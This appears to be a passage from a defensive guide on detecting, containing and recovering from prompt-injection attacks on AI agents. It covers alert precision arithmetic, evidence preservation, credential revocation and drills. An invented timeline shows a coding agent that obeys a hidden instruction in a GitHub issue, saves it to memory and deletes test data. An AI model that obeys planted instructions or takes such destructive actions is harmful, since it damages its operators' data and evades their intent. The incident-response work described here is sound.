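Elastic could presumably catch more by removing the exception for installed programs, but every developer tool with an AI feature might then trigger the rule, which Elastic already tags "Noise: High". Splunk leaves its own rule off by default and gives each match a low risk score of 15, which makes more sense for one clue among several than for an urgent alert.

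Alerts based on what people type to an AI assistant have the same problem. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that Microsoft treats its own jailbreak flag as only a possible sign of an attack. Microsoft also suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but heavy users, automated workflows and testing can produce that many.

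### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and one of them is malicious. A detection rule catches 90% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. That sounds accurate, but it produces about 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alerts a day and an average of 0.9 real ones. The share of alerts that are real is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

At five minutes each, the alerts would take one analyst more than eight hours a day, and the analyst would have to dismiss about 110 false alerts for each real one. Even a rule that caught every malicious call would raise the share of real alerts only to 1%, because almost all the alerts come from harmless calls.

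The company can require a second signal before it alerts anyone. Suppose this signal appears in 80% of the malicious calls that the original rule caught and 1% of the harmless calls it flagged. The company can also apply the original rule only to calls that could do serious damage. In the last row of the table, 2,000 of the daily calls, including the malicious one, can delete data or send it outside the company.

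| Approach | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, all calls | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Two signals with separate causes | 1 | 0.72 | 42% |
| Two signals that often share a cause | 20 | 0.72 | 3.5% |
| One signal, high-consequence calls only | 2 | 0.9 | 31% |

Requiring both signals reduces the catch rate from 90% to 72%, and it leaves many more false alerts if the same harmless events set off both. In the third row, the second signal also fires for 20% of the original false alerts. A software release could cause this overlap by making an agent contact new addresses and edit its settings within the same few minutes.

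The two events in a good pair should therefore share few innocent explanations. An agent that reads a stranger's text and then edits its own instructions is much more suspicious than one that does only one of these. Elastic has a rule that reports malware alerts only if an AI tool started the program involved, directly or through other programs. TechInformed describes a similar method in Microsoft's playbook, which looks for credential-theft alerts and changes to AI deployments that occur within the same hour.

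Ranking by consequence doesn't lower the catch rate for the calls that matter most, but it leaves out others, such as reading a stored key, when the agent has deleted nothing and may not yet have sent anything. Alerts for these lower-risk calls can go into a daily list, where an analyst can look for several from the same agent.

The share of real alerts also determines what the company can automate. If every alert automatically paused the agent, the original rule would pause about 100 harmless runs a day. Pausing two a day is probably acceptable when the calls could delete important data, and the agent would be paused before anyone had read the alert.

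### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Official guidance on attacks like these is still in progress. NIST's *AI Incident Response* outlines plans for two projects, one on cyberattacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. Until the first is complete, responders must rely largely on industry guidance, which is inconsistent about what to do first.

Microsoft advises "containment before investigation", with the investigation running in parallel, while CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment. If an agent is deleting files, it could delete thousands more while a responder following CoSAI makes the copies. But a responder who follows Microsoft's advice by shutting down the machine loses whatever was in its working memory, possibly including the agent's current context.

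A company can avoid most of this conflict by preparing a way to pause the agent. If tool calls pass through a gateway, a responder can block them there and leave the agent's program running. Pausing the virtual machine that runs the agent also stops the agent and preserves the machine's working memory. Logs in a separate store are already safe, so the responder doesn't have to copy them before acting.

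If the agent is deleting data or sending it out, the responder should stop it at once, even if that loses some evidence. If it is only checking for instructions, the responder may have time to watch it and learn where the instructions come from. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, says a response plan should include guidance on when to watch and when to intervene. Before watching, the responder should remove the agent's permissions to delete and send data, because the attacker could instruct it to do either next.

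Saul warns that stopping an agent can also leave other systems corrupted, and that containment sometimes does more harm than the attacker. An agent halted during a database migration, for instance, might leave half the records in the old format. He recommends deciding in advance how to stop each component, how that would affect the business and who has the authority to accept those effects.

*AI-IRS*, a response framework from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), also warns that a company that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to. If three of a company's 43 agents read a malicious page, for example, good logs let it stop those three and keep the rest running.

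### The order of response

The steps below assume that the agent's owner controls the machine it runs on. With enough people, several steps can overlap.

1. **Stop tool calls and scheduled runs.** Blocking the current run isn't enough if a scheduler starts another in 30 minutes. The block should also cover sub-agents and jobs already in the queue.
2. **Isolate the host.** Cut the machine's network connections but leave it switched on. An injected instruction may have installed ordinary malware, which a block on tool calls wouldn't stop.
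3. **Preserve logs and memory.** Copy the disk, the working memory, the agent's stored notes, its settings and its installed tools. Record a hash of each copy and who handled it, and ask outside providers to keep their logs.
4. **Revoke credentials at the services that issued them.** Deleting a key from the machine does nothing to the attacker's copy.
5. **Remove stored instructions and poisoned tools.** Include the page, message or package that brought them in, and any copies in other agents.
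6. **Rebuild from a clean image.** The image should predate the earliest sign of the attack.
7. **Restore the data and verify it.** Check it against records that the agent could not have changed.

Step 4 should come first if a key may have left the machine, because isolating the host doesn't stop an attacker who is already using the key elsewhere. Disabling an account is usually better than deleting it, because deletion may remove some of its history. The responder should then try the old credential to confirm that the service rejects it, since tokens already issued may still work.

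Responders in a hurry can easily miss a credential. Saul lists service accounts, API keys, access tokens, trust between agents, credentials for build pipelines and the secrets of the software that coordinates agents. He recommends an inventory in which each one has a human owner and a tested way to revoke it. Responders should also look for keys and accounts that the agent created during the attack. New credentials should go only to the rebuilt machine, because an attacker who is still on the old one could steal them too.

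CoSAI suggests resetting an agent's memory as one way to contain the agent. A responder should copy the memory first, because the planted text may be the best evidence of how the attack worked. An AI assistant used to examine that evidence should run in a sandbox, as CoSAI advises for AI forensic tools, because the evidence contains text written to hijack a model.

### Why a restart or a new model may not help

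Restarting an agent clears its current context, but the program then rebuilds it from the instruction files, memory and tool descriptions, including anything the attacker added to them. A restart can also trigger the next stage of an attack. Elastic notes that an unauthorised tool server in a configuration file runs commands the next time someone uses the AI tool.

Switching to another model leaves all those files in place. The new model may ignore the planted instructions, so the agent looks clean, but the instructions can take effect again if a scheduled job uses a weaker model. Switching also doesn't help if the attacker has put malicious code in a tool, as in the fake Postmark server, or installed ordinary malware.

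Before the rebuild, the team should therefore search:

- instruction files, including any that the agent reads on a schedule
- long-term memory and saved summaries
- scheduled tasks and shell startup files
- approval settings and the list of tool servers
- installed skills and packages
- project files that run commands when someone opens or builds the project
- the original page, email, ticket or repository
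- other agents that read the same source or received a summary of it

Searching by recorded source is more reliable than searching for the attacker's exact words, because it finds every entry from a run that had read the malicious page. A text search alone can miss entries, because the agent may have paraphrased the attacker's words when it saved a note.

The rebuilt agent shouldn't reconnect to any folder or cloud memory the team hasn't checked. Its instruction files should come from a reviewed copy, and its memory should start empty or from a version saved before the attack.

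### From first alert to verified restore

The following invented timeline uses the company from the earlier example, whose coding agent fixes problems that people report in its public GitHub repository. The agent can no longer access production data, but it still manages files in a test environment, where a cap limits it to deleting 20 objects a minute.

| Time | Event or response |
|---|---|
| Monday 16:10 | The agent reads a stranger's issue with a hidden instruction and saves a note to check that issue for tasks. The memory log records the change, but no rule flags it. |
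| Tuesday 02:20 | A scheduled run loads the note and reads a new comment on the issue. |
| 02:27 | The agent overwrites three settings files in the test environment. |
| 02:30 | It begins deleting test data at the maximum rate. |
| 02:33 | The storage service has counted 60 deletions by an agent that rarely makes five in a day. The run has also read a stranger's text, so the alert wakes the on-call engineer. |
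| 02:38 | She blocks the agent's tool calls and turns off its schedule. By now it has deleted 8 × 20 = 160 objects. |
| 02:42 | She cuts the build machine's network connections and pauses it. |
| 02:45–02:55 | She copies its disk, working memory, notes and settings, and stops the log store from deleting old entries. |
| 02:55–03:10 | She disables the agent's cloud role and GitHub token at each service and confirms that both fail. |
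| 03:10–05:30 | Two colleagues trace the note to the issue. They find that a support agent has saved a summary of the same issue, so they pause that agent too. They keep a copy of each entry, then remove both entries and the issue. |
| 08:30 | The team rebuilds the machine from Friday's image, with reviewed instruction files, Monday morning's notes and new credentials. |
| 09:15 | It restores the 160 objects to a separate location. The storage log also shows the three overwritten files, so the team restores their earlier versions. |
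| 10:30 | All 163 files match the hashes in the storage service's records, and the application's tests pass. A trial run of the rebuilt agent contacts no unexpected address. |

The company took almost eight hours to go from the first alert to a verified restore, but the agent deleted data for only eight minutes. The cap and the quick block therefore limited the loss more than anything the team did afterwards. If the team had counted only deletions, it would have missed the overwritten settings files.

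The engineer revoked the credentials at least 17 minutes after blocking the tool calls. The delay was reasonable because the storage log showed that every deletion had come from the build machine, and nothing suggested that the agent had read a key. If there had been any sign that the credentials were used from another address, she should have revoked them before blocking the tool calls.

The company could have caught the attack on Monday with a rule that flags memory changes in any run that has read untrusted text. The rule would have flagged the note about ten hours before the first deletion. It might also flag many harmless notes, so the company could hold flagged notes for review instead of paging someone each time.

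CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and management approval at the main stages, so the agent shouldn't get all its permissions back at 10:30. The company might let the agent read and suggest changes for two days, then restore its right to push code, and keep its deletion rights off for two weeks. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends a watch period after each stage, with written conditions for ending it, because a single successful test is weak evidence about a system whose output varies.

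CoSAI suggests holding a review within one to two weeks and submitting what the company learned to MITRE ATLAS. The company should take the technique numbers from ATLAS itself, because CoSAI's case studies use numbers such as AT1070, which don't follow the ATLAS format.

### A drill that tests the plan

Microsoft asks for at least one discussion exercise a year on an AI incident, while CoSAI recommends one every quarter, along with hands-on drills that measure response times. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who may switch off an agent, but testing the switch itself requires a hands-on drill.

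The drill can use the same kind of disposable copy as a red-team exercise. The testers plant a harmless instruction both in the agent's notes and in a folder that survives a rebuild. The instruction makes the agent contact a test server on a schedule and later delete some dummy files. The responders start with only the alert, while one person outside their team knows the details and can stop the exercise.

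The testers then record:

- **Time to stop:** how long the agent kept deleting after its first deletion, and how many objects it removed.
- **Revocation:** whether each service rejects the old credentials when a tester tries them from another machine.
- **Evidence:** whether the responders can name the source of the instruction, every tool call and every address the agent contacted, without asking the agent.
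- **Removal:** whether the rebuilt agent contacts the test server during its next few scheduled runs.
- **Restoration:** whether the restored files match a list of hashes that the testers kept elsewhere.
- **Side effects:** which legitimate jobs failed when the responders stopped the agent.

Microsoft aims to have at least one containment step that responders can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. That is too slow for an agent that can delete data. Even an agent capped at 20 deletions a minute could delete 1,200 objects in an hour. A company should base its target on the loss it can accept. If it can accept losing 200 objects at that rate, it has ten minutes from the first deletion to stop the agent, including the time the alert takes to arrive.

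At least one drill should take place at night or when the agent's usual engineer is away. Otherwise, the team may not discover that the plan depends on one person's password or memory until it fails during a real attack.

MITRE tells testers to remove their accounts, altered data and persistent instructions after the test. The testers should work from their own list of these changes and compare that list with what the responders found. If the responders left a planted instruction in place, they would have put a compromised agent back into service.
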